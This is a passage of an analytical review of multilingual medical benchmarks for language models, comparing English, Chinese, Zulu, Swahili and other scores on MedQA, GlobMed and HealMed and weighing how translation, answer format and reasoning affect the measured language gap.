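MedQA has questions in English from the United States, in simplified Chinese from Mainland China and in traditional Chinese from Taiwan. Its scores can't show whether models are equally good at medicine in each language, because almost everything else about the three tests differs too. In 2020 the best systems that Jin and colleagues tried scored 70.1% on the Mainland Chinese questions, almost twice the 36.7% on the American ones, and 42.0% on those from Taiwan. (The introduction of their paper swaps the two Chinese-language figures, but the abstract and results tables match those given here.)

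### One benchmark, three different tests

Nearly all the American questions describe a patient, but Jin and colleagues found that only 25 of 100 sampled questions from Mainland China and 31 of 100 from Taiwan did. The rest asked for a single fact, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia. These questions usually take one step of reasoning, while patient cases take several.

The systems that answered the questions also differed. Each one searched a set of textbooks for useful passages and then picked an option, but the textbooks, language models and amount of training data varied by exam.

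| | United States | Mainland China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient cases, of 100 sampled | 98 | 25 | 31 |
| Language the system read | English | Simplified Chinese | English, from Google Translate |
| Textbooks searched | 18 English | 33 Chinese | The same 18 English |
| Questions for training | 10,178 | 27,400 | 11,298 |
| Search found full evidence for the answer | 24% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy, keyword search alone | 36.1% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
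| Accuracy, best system | 36.7% | 70.1% | 42.0% |

Keyword search alone did about equally well on all three exams. Only trained neural models scored much higher on the Mainland exam, and the models for that exam had nearly three times as many questions to learn from.

The mix of question types explains only part of the difference. On the Mainland exam, the search found full evidence for 83% of the single-fact questions and 52% of the patient cases, though the 52% is a rough figure because it comes from only 25 questions. If 98% of the Mainland questions had been patient cases, as in the United States, the overall figure would have been about 53%, still more than double the American 24%. The official Chinese textbooks may have matched their exam more closely.

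The Taiwanese score measures how well systems answer questions translated from Chinese into English, so it doesn't show how well AI handles medicine in Chinese. Jin and colleagues translated the questions and gave them to the English systems because Taiwanese medical students use the same textbooks as American ones. *PersianMedQA* (2025), which introduces a Persian–English benchmark, criticises this approach for distorting clinical terms and missing culture-specific practices. The first objection has little force here, because the medical terms in the Taiwanese questions were already in English.

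### Four causes of a difference

Any difference between scores in two languages can have at least four causes:

observed difference = difference in ability + difference in item difficulty + effect of translation + effect of answer format

Ability here means how well the model can use its medical knowledge in each language, which is what a hospital wants to know. The four effects aren't strictly additive, since a clumsy translation probably lowers scores more on hard questions than on easy ones. But the formula shows why we can't infer the ability difference from one observed number unless the test's design removes the other three effects or measures them separately.

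Problems with answer format can also lower a model's score in one language, and they are easy to overlook. For *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built GlobMed, a collection of medical test items in 20 languages, and tested 56 models on part of it. In one task, BioNLI, the model reads a scientific passage and decides whether a stated conclusion follows from it or contradicts it. Qwen3-14B scored about 69% in English and 2.4% in Wolof, a language of Senegal. A model that understood no Wolof would still score about 50% by guessing between the two options, so Qwen3-14B almost certainly failed to give its answers in a usable form.

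Scores on the same task can also overstate a model's ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 50% in English and 71% in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-72B scored about 65% in English and 71% in Wolof. About 71% of the test items share one official answer, so a model that always picks it scores about 71% without understanding the passage. This is a more plausible explanation for the higher scores than the models reading Yoruba or Wolof better than English.

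### Native and translated benchmarks

A native benchmark removes the effect of translation. Its questions were written for people who work in that language, so the wording is natural and the content usually fits local practice. But the questions and their difficulty differ between languages. Researchers could compare a model with human candidates on each exam, but Jin and colleagues published no human scores, and candidates also differ between countries.

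A translated benchmark removes most of the difference in difficulty between languages, because every language has the same questions. It also makes comparisons more precise, since researchers can count the questions that a model gets right in one language and wrong in another. But translation can introduce errors, and these don't affect all languages equally, because the model reads the original in one language, usually English, and a translation in the others. Answer format can still affect scores whether the questions are translated or written separately in each language, so researchers have to count unusable answers separately.

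Translating in both directions would help to separate ability from translation. Suppose a model's ability gives it a lead of L points in English over Spanish, and reading a translation costs it t points in either language. Then

English lead on items first written in English = L + t

English lead on items first written in Spanish = L − t

If the two leads are 8 and 2 points, L is 5 and t is 3. This assumes that both sets of items are equally sensitive to language, which may not be true of real exams. GlobMed includes exam questions first written in Spanish as well as questions first written in English. Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps among higher-resource languages when they used the Spanish-source items and measured every language against Spanish. This pattern would appear if translation lowered scores, but also if models had a general advantage in English, because the other languages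 would then score closer to Spanish than to English.

*CURE-Med* (2026) used a language model to write each question in 13 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, from the health information website MedlinePlus. It didn't use exam questions or translators, but the model can make mistakes in Yoruba just as a translator can, and the 13 versions may differ in difficulty. None of the versions is in English, so the benchmark can't measure a gap from English.

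### Which languages have benchmarks?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, counted the languages in 56 medical benchmarks published between 2018 and July 2025. English appeared in 45 of them and Chinese in 17, so at least six used both. Arabic, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi each appeared in only about two to six.

The table lists some of the main multilingual collections, plus HeadQA, an important Spanish source for later ones. Most of the sizes come from Yang and colleagues and from *HealMed* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that medical experts corrected by hand.

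| Benchmark | Languages | Source | Size | Native or translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | English, simplified and traditional Chinese | Licensing exams and practice sites | 61,097 questions | Native |
| HeadQA | Spanish | Exams for specialist posts in Spain | 5,399 questions in its training and test sets | Native |
| MMedBench | 6 | Existing question sets | 53,566 questions | Combined sets, different items in each language |
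| MedExpQA | 4 | Spanish specialist exam | 2,488 records | Machine-translated, then revised by hand |
| WorldMedQA-V | 4, plus English | Exam questions with images | 568 questions | Native, each paired with an English version |
| BRIDGE | 9 | 59 collections of clinical text | 1.4 million samples | Native |
| GlobMed | 20 | 11 existing datasets | Over 800,000 entries | Machine-translated |
| HealMed | 9 | 9 existing datasets | 9,000 entries | Machine-translated, then corrected by experts |

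The datasets' sizes aren't directly comparable because GlobMed counts each translation as a separate entry. Its 800,000 entries cover about 46,000 distinct items, most of them repeated in 20 languages.

Several native benchmarks each cover one country's exams, including KorMedMCQA for Korean, MedQA-SWE for Swedish and FrenchMedMCQA for French. They are useful for comparing models within one language. Comparing a KorMedMCQA score with a MedQA-SWE score would have the same problem as comparing MedQA's own three scores.

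New benchmarks also cover much smaller languages. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) covers Tetun, an official language of East Timor, and compares human and AI translations of 100 documents. On a five-point scale, evaluators gave the human translations 4.53 for medical accuracy and the AI translations 4.18. The gap in fluency was wider, at 4.33 against 3.86. AI translation into Tetun is therefore usable but clearly worse. This matters for GlobMed, the collection in the table with the most languages, because it relies on machine translation.

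### How GlobMed translated its items

Yang and colleagues started with 49,147 items and removed 3,222 that were incomplete, badly organised or barely medical. They then translated the rest in four steps:

1. Software picked out the medical terms and looked them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs.
2. A language model wrote a draft, using the dictionary's translations.
3. A language model in the role of a translation expert listed problems in the draft.
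4. A language model in the role of a senior reviser produced the final version from that list.

The researchers instructed the translation models to leave numbers, units and decimal points unchanged and to add no explanations. For the main translator, they compared several systems, including GPT-4o, Google Translate and DeepL, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which medical experts rated highest. They later switched to Claude 4.0 Sonnet, which is also one of the 56 models tested and may process its own phrasing more easily than other models do.

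The dictionary covers only Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. It could not help with Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, although models probably know the medical vocabulary of those languages least well.

Steps 3 and 4 may also miss errors that a human would catch. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) warns that a model checking its own translation tends to confirm its own biases, flagging correct Swedish as wrong and making terms more like English. Models from three different families reviewed that benchmark's drafts, but the final Swedish text includes only corrections that followed fixed rules, and none that a model wrote freely.

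Two medical experts per language independently rated 300 GlobMed translations in each of six languages. Average accuracy was 4.93 out of 5 in French, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba. The two Yoruba experts' accuracy ratings fell into the same broad band (1–2, 3 or 4–5) for only 53% of the translations, so it is uncertain how inaccurate the Yoruba translations are. Wolof and Zulu were not among the six languages.

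One GlobMed item shows how translation can change what a question tests. A pregnant woman has burning when she urinates, and the doctor finds no "costovertebral angle tenderness", which is pain over the kidneys that would suggest the infection had spread there. The Yoruba version leaves that phrase in English, while the Zulu version describes it in Zulu. A model with weak Yoruba can still read the most important clue, so the two versions don't test the same skill.

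### How HealMed's experts corrected them

HealMed contains 1,000 items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Each language has 300 exam questions, with 75 from MedQA, 75 from HeadQA and the rest from two other collections. In another 300 items, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a medical text, and the remaining 400 require a free-text answer. The translations came from GlobMed, except the Thai ones, which GPT-5.5 produced.

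Two experts fluent in English and the other language reviewed every translation. The first compared it with the English, rated its accuracy, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5, and corrected it where necessary. The second independently rated the uncorrected translation, checked the first expert's corrections and fixed any remaining errors. The work took two years and involved 23 physicians and other medical experts.

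On average, the experts rated the machine translations 4.72 for accuracy, 4.71 for fluency and 4.88 for completeness. Such high averages are possible even with a few serious errors. If 90% of translations deserved a 5 and 10% deserved a 2, the average would be 4.7. In a set of 75 exam questions, seven or eight would be badly translated, which could change a model's score by up to about 10 percentage points.

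### What the corrections did to the scores

The HealMed team ran 14 models on both the machine-translated and the corrected versions of the exam and inference items. They adjusted each change in score for the change on the English items, which needed no translation. The average size of the adjusted changes, whether up or down, was largest in Zulu (5.8 points), Thai (4.9) and Swahili (3.8).

| Language | Accuracy of machine translation, out of 5 | Words the experts changed | Average shift in score, points |
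|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.87 | 12.1% | Under 3.8 |
| Spanish | 4.92 | 1.0% | Under 3.8 |
| Portuguese | 4.74 | 2.7% | Under 3.8 |
| Japanese | 4.70 | 5.7% | Under 3.8 |
| Chinese | 4.73 | 5.2% | Under 3.8 |
| Thai | 4.71 | 9.1% | 4.9 |
| Swahili | 4.50 | 1.8% | 3.8 |
| Zulu | 4.60 | 1.1% | 5.8 |

*HealMed* concludes that translation quality materially affects scores. That is plausible for Thai, where the experts changed 9.1% of the words, but harder to believe for Zulu, where scores shifted the most although the experts changed only about 1.1% of the words. German had the most changes and a smaller shift than Zulu, though some of the changes only fixed formatting. A single word can decide a question if it is "not" or a drug's name, but random variation is another possible explanation.

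Averages that ignore direction are never zero, even when nothing has really changed. If a share c of a model's answers flips at random between right and wrong from one run to the next, the expected shift on n items is roughly

average shift = 0.8 × √(c / n)

If 20% of answers flip, this gives 4.1 points for 75 items and 2.9 for 150. HealMed averages over four sets of 75 and two of 150, so chance alone would produce about 3.7 points. A leading model probably changes far fewer than 20% of its answers, but a weak model that is partly guessing in Zulu could easily change more. The English scores rose by an average of 0.2 points between the two runs, but rises and falls cancel out in that average, so it doesn't rule out large random shifts in individual scores.

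*Recovered in Translation* (2026) found that new automated translations of general, non-medical benchmarks into eight European languages mostly led to higher scores than older translations. This would be expected if bad translation mainly made questions harder to understand. There were some exceptions, including a Bulgarian test on which a professional translation led to still higher scores. In HealMed, however, corrections raised scores for some combinations of language and dataset and lowered them for others. Random variation would produce this, but so might replacing literal wording, which a model can easily map back to English, with more natural phrases.

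Some corrections adapted the wording to how doctors speak rather than fixing errors. A Thai clinician told the HealMed team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors often keep the English. A Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms but kept English abbreviations for common tests and scans. Putting an English term back into a Thai question makes it more natural to a Thai doctor, and probably easier for a model trained mostly on English.

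Correcting the Thai translations shifted scores by 4.9 points, nearly as much as the gap to English, which was 5.9 points on the corrected items. The gap for Zulu was 28.9 points, far larger than the change from corrections, though translation errors the experts missed could explain some of it. None of the 23 experts lists an affiliation in Africa. The Zulu reviewers may still have been fluent, but a second check by clinicians who practise in Zulu would make the 1.1% revision rate easier to trust.

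## How large is the language gap on the same questions, and what narrows it?

GlobMed and HealMed contain the same questions in every language, so the difference between a model's English and Zulu scores is a usable, though imperfect, measure of its language gap. The gap depends heavily on the model and the language. In HealMed, the five proprietary models score 6 to 13 points lower in Zulu than in English. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drop about 50 points, to near the score expected from guessing.

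### Twelve languages and 56 models

Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 44 open-weight models on GlobMed-Bench, which covers 12 of GlobMed's 20 languages. Eight of these languages have plenty of digital text, and the other four are Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Four of the six datasets consist of exam questions (MedQA, HeadQA, MedExpQA and MMLU-Pro), and the other two (BioNLI and MedNLI) test inference. The researchers gave the instructions in the language of the questions and ran every combination of model, dataset and language five times.

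Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score across all languages and datasets (77.25%), just ahead of o4-mini (77.22%) and GPT-5 (75.98%). GPT-5 could probably have done better, because the researchers set its reasoning effort to "minimal". The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 74.74%, and the worst scored about 15%.

The MedNLI scores show how much performance differs between languages. In MedNLI, the model reads a passage from a patient's medical history and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

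| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 86.35% | 85.63% | 80.39% | 65.65% | 54.05% | 43.22% |
| o4-mini | 88.76% | 87.79% | 79.10% | 67.75% | 51.86% | 21.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.48% | 70.12% | 67.14% | 62.22% | 59.20% | 46.91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.66% | 78.30% | 68.35% | 56.88% | 57.84% | 34.52% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.75% | 73.32% | 71.93% | 55.62% | 38.73% | 24.54% |
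| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.31% | 82.73% | 49.33% | 32.43% | 33.65% | 34.06% |

GPT-5 and o4-mini do almost as well in Spanish as in English. They lose 6 to 10 points in Swahili and about 21 in Zulu, and they get only about half the items right in Yoruba. Swahili and Wolof both count as lower-resource languages, but GPT-5's gap is seven times as large in Wolof as in Swahili. In Wolof, o4-mini scores 21.67%, which is worse than guessing and again suggests unusable answers.

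Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 13 points lower in Spanish than in English, but only three points lower in Swahili than in Spanish. It is unlikely to be nearly as weak in Spanish as in Swahili, so something about the translated instructions or answer labels may have lowered its scores in every language except English.

Yang and colleagues report statistically significant gaps in the four African languages for nearly every model. Their test treats the five runs as separate evidence. Repeated runs on the same questions show that a gap is reproducible, but not that it would appear on different questions. This limitation matters little for a 20-point gap on MedNLI's roughly 1,400 items, but it matters for gaps of about one point, such as o4-mini's between English and Spanish.

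### HealMed's averages

*HealMed* tested 14 models, the newest of which, Claude Sonnet 5, came out in June 2026. It averaged results from its six exam and inference datasets with equal weight. For one model in one language, that average has a margin of error of roughly three to four points.

The 14 models scored an average of 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. The drops in Swahili and Zulu were much larger, and the published scores show that they differed greatly between the two kinds of model.

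| Language | Mean loss, all 14 models | Five proprietary models | Nine open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 5.9 points | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 3.7 | 21.9 |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 9.4 | 39.7 |

Few of the models are therefore close to the mean of 28.9 points in Zulu. The mean would also have been lower if the team had tested more proprietary models.

*HealMed* also compares the six higher-resource languages with the three lower-resource ones, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The proprietary models score only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the lower-resource group, partly because it includes Thai, in which models do about as well as in Japanese. In Zulu alone, the proprietary models score from 5.7 points (GPT-5.4) to 13.2 points (Claude Sonnet 5) lower than in English.

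Two models with nearly the same overall score can have very different language gaps. Qwen2.5-72B averages 65.0% across the nine languages and Gemma-3-27B averages 65.3%, but the gap between higher- and lower-resource languages is 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 points for Gemma. Qwen leads 77.0% to 70.8% in English but trails 25.7% to 49.8% in Zulu. A clinic with Zulu-speaking patients that chose between them on English scores would pick the model that does worse in Zulu, though even Gemma's Zulu score is hardly good enough for clinical use.

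### MedQA in English, Swahili and Zulu

The table gives the scores on HealMed's 75 MedQA questions. Equal scores share a rank.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Rank in English | Rank in Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.67% | 94.67% | 92.00% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.67% | 89.33% | 78.67% | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 93.33% | 92.00% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.00% | 97.33% | 88.00% | 4 | 3 |
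| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 89.33% | 70.67% | 36.00% | 5 | 10 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 89.33% | 54.67% | 45.33% | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.00% | 90.67% | 74.67% | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.33% | 69.33% | 34.67% | 8 | 11 |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.33% | 58.67% | 53.33% | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.00% | 58.67% | 42.67% | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.00% | 42.67% | 22.67% | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.33% | 57.33% | 49.33% | 12 | 7 |
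| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 62.67% | 46.67% | 4.00% | 13 | 14 |
| MediPhi | 58.67% | 25.33% | 21.33% | 14 | 13 |

The English ranking still predicts the Zulu one fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Much of that correlation comes from the proprietary models' lead. Among the nine open-weight models, it is only about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one fewer question correctly in English than Qwen3-32B with reasoning, but 29 more in Zulu.

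With 75 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points at 92% accuracy and 11 at 50%. Each model also answered each question only once, at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. GPT-5.4 got four more questions right in Swahili than in English. Its medical knowledge is presumably no better in Swahili, so a difference of four questions can easily be noise. The drops from English to Zulu, three questions for GPT-5.4 and two for Gemini 3 Flash, can easily be noise too.

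Claude Opus 4.8 answered 74 of 75 MedQA questions correctly in English but only 59 in Zulu. That drop is too large to be chance, because at least 15 questions went from right to wrong and at most one went from wrong to right. But MedQA is also where the model's score fell most, by 20 percentage points, compared with 7 to 13 on the other three exam sets and an average of about 10 across all six datasets.

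o4-mini dates from April 2025 and still did better in Zulu than both Claude models from 2026. It always reasons before it answers. The Claude models may have answered immediately, which would also explain why Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 88% in English.

### Scores worse than guessing

With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B got three of the 75 MedQA questions right in Zulu. Random guessing would get about 15 right with five options per question, or 19 with four. On the other exam sets in Zulu, the model got six, four and one right out of 75. Yet it scored 55.33% on BioNLI and 30.67% on MedNLI, close to the 50% and 33% expected from guessing.

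This looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a lack of medical knowledge. If Qwen's usable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most about a fifth of its MedQA answers were usable. *HealMed* limited multiple-choice answers to 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That is more than enough for a single letter, but a model that began by explaining its choice in Zulu would have run out of tokens before giving the letter.

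A few other scores look suspicious for the same reason. MedGemma-27B scored 53.33% on MedQA in Zulu but 14.67% on MedExpQA, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.33% on HeadQA. Format failures matter to a hospital whose software needs answers in a fixed form. A different prompt might fix them, but it would do little for a model that can't understand Zulu.

### Do the two benchmarks agree?

To check the size of the gap, the table compares how much seven models' MedNLI scores drop from English to Zulu. All seven have complete results in both benchmarks.

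| Model | Loss in GlobMed-Bench | Loss in HealMed |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.0 points | 11.3 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.6 | 40.7 |
| MediPhi | 52.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 64.9 | 50.0 |

The models fall in the same order in both columns, except that the last two swap places. It therefore seems well established which models have large gaps, at least on this dataset. The size of each gap is less certain, because the two estimates for a model differ by up to 15 points. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because HealMed's Zulu items are corrected versions of GlobMed's.

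o4-mini's gap is only about half as large in HealMed. Sampling 150 items could move its Zulu score by six or seven points, but the score is almost 12 points higher than in GlobMed-Bench. Better translations may account for some of the difference, though the experts changed only about 1% of the Zulu words. Different instructions could explain the rest.

### Why models do worse in some languages

Yang and colleagues suggest several causes whose effects probably add up. The most obvious is that models are trained on little text in these languages. More than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from English sources. Medical text in these languages is even scarcer. A model's training text might include the everyday Zulu word for a cough but no Zulu description of an enlarged spleen alongside the diseases that cause it.

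The software that splits text into tokens may also put some languages at a disadvantage, because it tends to keep common words whole and break rare ones into fragments. "Breathing" is likely to be a single token, while the Zulu "ukuphefumula" (to breathe) might become "uku", "phe", "fum" and "ula". The model then has to work out the meaning from fragments that also appear in unrelated words and that it has rarely seen together. A question in Zulu also takes more tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.

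A model may understand a question but reason less well in the language it is written in. *Med-CoReasoner* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 did better on health questions when told to think in English than when told to think in the language of the question. The difference was largest for questions in Swahili.

Some models switch to English on their own. *HealMed* examined 15 free-text answers from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B in each of three languages. All 15 Chinese answers showed reasoning in Chinese. Nine Japanese answers showed their reasoning, seven of them in Japanese. Seven Thai answers showed their reasoning, all in English. The switch doesn't seem to hurt accuracy, because the same model scored 86.67% on MedQA in Thai and 85.33% in Japanese.

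These studies don't measure how much each cause contributes to the gap. But Gemini 3 Flash answered 69 of 75 questions correctly in Zulu, so none of the causes is a permanent barrier.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models usually score higher. In GlobMed-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 74.56%, compared with 69.15% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning. Reasoning also added 4.7 to 6.1 points for three sizes of Qwen3 and nearly 8 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but the smaller Phi-4-mini scored 2.6 points lower with it.

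A model with a higher average score doesn't necessarily have a smaller language gap. On one 125-question exam set in GlobMed-Bench, R1 beat V3 by 3 points in English and by 15 to 17 in Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, which would be a large reduction in the gap. On MedNLI, however, R1 scored slightly lower than V3 overall, and in Swahili it scored 59.46% compared with V3's 68.10%.

*HealMed* offers a cleaner comparison because it includes Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The table gives averages over the six datasets and also pairs two medical models with the general models they are based on.

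| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67.4% | 37.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 81.8% | 65.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.8% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.9% | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 80.7% | 56.9% | 43.9% |

Reasoning nearly halved Qwen3-32B's gap between English and Swahili, from 30 points to 16. In Zulu, the score rose about as much as in English, so the gap stayed at about 50 points. Some of the Zulu improvement may just be better answer formatting.

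Reasoning probably helps most when a model understands enough of the question to reason about it. Phi-4's MedNLI scores fit this explanation. With reasoning, its score rose from 47.84% to 57.47% in Swahili but fell from 23.90% to 11.31% in Wolof, where it was already worse than random guessing.

### Medical training

Extra training on medical text has mixed effects. In GlobMed-Bench, MedGemma-27B scored 64.79%, compared with 58.84% for Gemma-3-27B. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 42.00%, compared with 37.74% for the Gemma model of the same size. Three of the HuatuoGPT-o1 models gained less than 4 points each. Several other medical models did worse than the general models they came from, some by more than 20 points.

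The results in *HealMed* are also mixed. MedGemma-27B gained 6 points over Gemma-3-27B in English but lost 9 in Zulu, so medical training appears to have widened the gap. Most of the Zulu loss comes from the suspicious 14.67% score on MedExpQA. Without that dataset, the loss is about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

HuatuoGPT-o1-72B gained 4 points over Qwen2.5-72B in English and 18 in Zulu, narrowing the gap from 51 points to 37. But its developers trained it both to reason and to answer medical questions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. On GlobMed-Bench's version of MedNLI, the same model scored 19.68% in Zulu, below Qwen2.5-72B's 32.43%. A hospital has little reason to expect a medical model to be better in a lower-resource language just because it is better in English.

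### Training in more languages

A more direct remedy is to train a model on medical questions in the languages where it does badly. Yang and colleagues trained four small models on GlobMed's training data in all 12 benchmark languages. For two of the models, they added worked answers from gpt-oss-120b. They had it answer each question three times and favoured questions on which it was consistently correct and gave similar reasoning. GPT-5-mini checked the reasoning, and they translated each worked answer into a randomly chosen one of the 12 languages.

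Training raised MedGemma-4B's average score from 42.00% to 57.30% and Qwen3-4B's from 43.80% to 62.17%. The trained Qwen model did better than Gemma-3-27B without this training, although Gemma is nearly seven times its size. Yang and colleagues report that the biggest improvements were in the lower-resource languages, where one score more than tripled.

Some of the improvement may come from learning which answer is most common in one dataset, BioNLI, rather than from better medical or language ability. Before training, MedGemma-4B averaged 32.38% on BioNLI, far below the roughly 71% it would have scored by always giving the most common official answer. Learning to do that would raise its average over the six datasets by 6.4 points, more than two-fifths of its total gain. For Qwen3-4B, the same change would account for 5.8 of the 18.4 points gained.

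A tripled score can also be less impressive than it sounds. Qwen3-4B scored 11.01% on MedNLI in Yoruba before training, and it could triple that just by learning to guess in the right format.

The training and test questions came from the same collections and went through the same translation process. Testing the models on new questions, ideally ones first written in Swahili or Yoruba, would show how much of the improvement holds for them. Hospitals can't download the trained models, because some of the training data came from MedNLI, which has access restrictions to protect patients' privacy. But most of GlobMed's data are public, so others could train their own models.

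### Translating into English first

A hospital can also leave the model alone and translate the question into English before asking it. This approach makes sense if the model knows the medicine but struggles with the language. Suppose translation preserves the meaning of a share s of the questions, and the model guesses on the rest. Then

score after translation = s × English score + (1 − s) × guessing score

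Translating first raises the score if

s > (direct Zulu score − guessing score) / (English score − guessing score)

If guessing on MedQA scores 25%, the translation would have to preserve the meaning of 96% of the questions before it helped Gemini 3 Flash. The threshold is 73% for Claude Opus 4.8, 60% for Gemma-3-27B, and 35% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B scores below 25% in Zulu, so almost any translation would help. Translating first is therefore most promising for hospitals that have to run an open model on their own machines, and could easily make the best proprietary models less accurate.

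Translated benchmarks would probably overstate the benefit of translating questions into English before a model answers them. Their Zulu questions were first written in English, so translating them back largely restores the original wording. A patient's own description in Zulu has no English original and may be harder to translate.

Gao and colleagues argue that machine translation is unreliable in lower-resource languages and can lose local clinical knowledge. They didn't report a direct test of translating the questions into English and answering them in English. The closest test they reported was of Structured-of-Thought, a prompting method that they describe as reasoning in English and then translating the output. On a set of medical exam questions in Swahili, GPT-4o scored 74.55% with this method and 76.08% without it.

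### Reasoning in two languages

Gao and colleagues' own system, Med-CoReasoner, combines English with the language of the question:

1. The model translates the question into English.
2. It reasons about the English and original versions separately.
3. It reduces each line of reasoning to a list of medical concepts. For a question about frostbite, the English list goes from severe frostbite through dry gangrene to cellulitis, a skin infection.
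4. The software starts with the English list and adds concepts from the other list that are similar enough to something already there.
5. It looks up relevant passages in the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, in both languages. For African languages it also searches a collection of translated health documents.
6. The model uses the combined list and the passages to answer in the original language.

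The researchers tested it on the medical part of Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam collection, with 1,505 questions per language. The last two columns show how far scores in Swahili fell below the average for German, French, Spanish and Italian.

| Model | Swahili, model alone | Swahili, with Med-CoReasoner | Gap, model alone | Gap, with Med-CoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 79.19% | 87.62% | 6.6 points | 1.2 points |
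| GPT-4o | 76.08% | 81.52% | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 68.11% | 82.19% | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.03% | 50.76% | 27.3 | 29.2 |

GPT-5.1 answered about 127 more Swahili questions correctly, far more than chance could explain. Qwen3-30B, which had the most room to improve, scored no higher on these questions. But its score rose from 27.22% to 39.01% on MMLU-ProX, a harder set of 687 health questions, so the method can sometimes help weak models. Swahili was the only African language in either exam set, so these results can't show whether the method would close the much larger gaps in Zulu or Wolof.

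Med-CoReasoner also uses reference material, and more computation than the models it is compared with. GPT-5.1 ran with low reasoning effort and might have scored higher with more reasoning effort. But in Swahili, Med-CoReasoner with GPT-4o scored 81.52%, compared with 77.94% for step-by-step reasoning combined with passages from the same reference collection and 77.31% for a vote over several answers. The extra computation and reference material therefore don't seem to explain its whole advantage.

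Gao and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. On MMLU-ProX, English reasoning was especially important for lower-resource languages. Removing the local-language reasoning and passages also lowered scores, more so in lower-resource languages than in Chinese or German. Without them, the system comes close to just translating the question and answering in English, so the drop is some evidence that translation alone loses something useful. Looking up passages slightly lowered scores in Italian and Swahili.

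The combined list of concepts is meant to preserve local medical knowledge, but it is less clear that it does. The software adds a local concept only if it resembles an English one, so a treatment or diagnosis with no English counterpart would be left out. The researchers also deliberately linked some French concepts to the wrong English ones. Ten wrong links lowered accuracy on MMLU-ProX only from 77.43% to 75.54%. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the links don't matter much.

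The system needs several model calls in sequence, which makes it slower and more expensive than asking once. Gao and colleagues recommend it for clinical uses that aren't urgent. They also trained three cheaper models on its written reasoning to try to transfer its benefits. Average scores were 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than with training on the original explanations, but the test covered only Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

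## Does the gap persist in free-text answers, and can AI graders measure it?

To answer a multiple-choice question in Zulu, a model has to understand Zulu but doesn't have to write it. The options supply the medical vocabulary, and the answer is a single letter. A patient who asks a chatbot about a new tablet needs whole sentences in Zulu, with the right words for the organ and the dose. Exam scores may therefore understate the language gap, though they may overstate it for models that understood the question but failed to return only a letter.

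Free-text answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones, which a script can check. Somebody has to read them, and few doctors who read Zulu have time to grade hundreds. Most studies use an AI grader instead. A low score in Zulu can then mean that the model writes Zulu badly or that the grader misreads it.

### An early test in four languages

Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in English and in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi translations. GPT-3.5 then compared each of its answers with an expert's. The table shows the totals across three datasets.

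| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradicted the expert's | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |
| Answers rated fuller and more appropriate than the expert's | 90% | 80% | 77% | 54% |
| Human agreement with GPT-3.5's grading | 94% | 95% | 78% | 84% |

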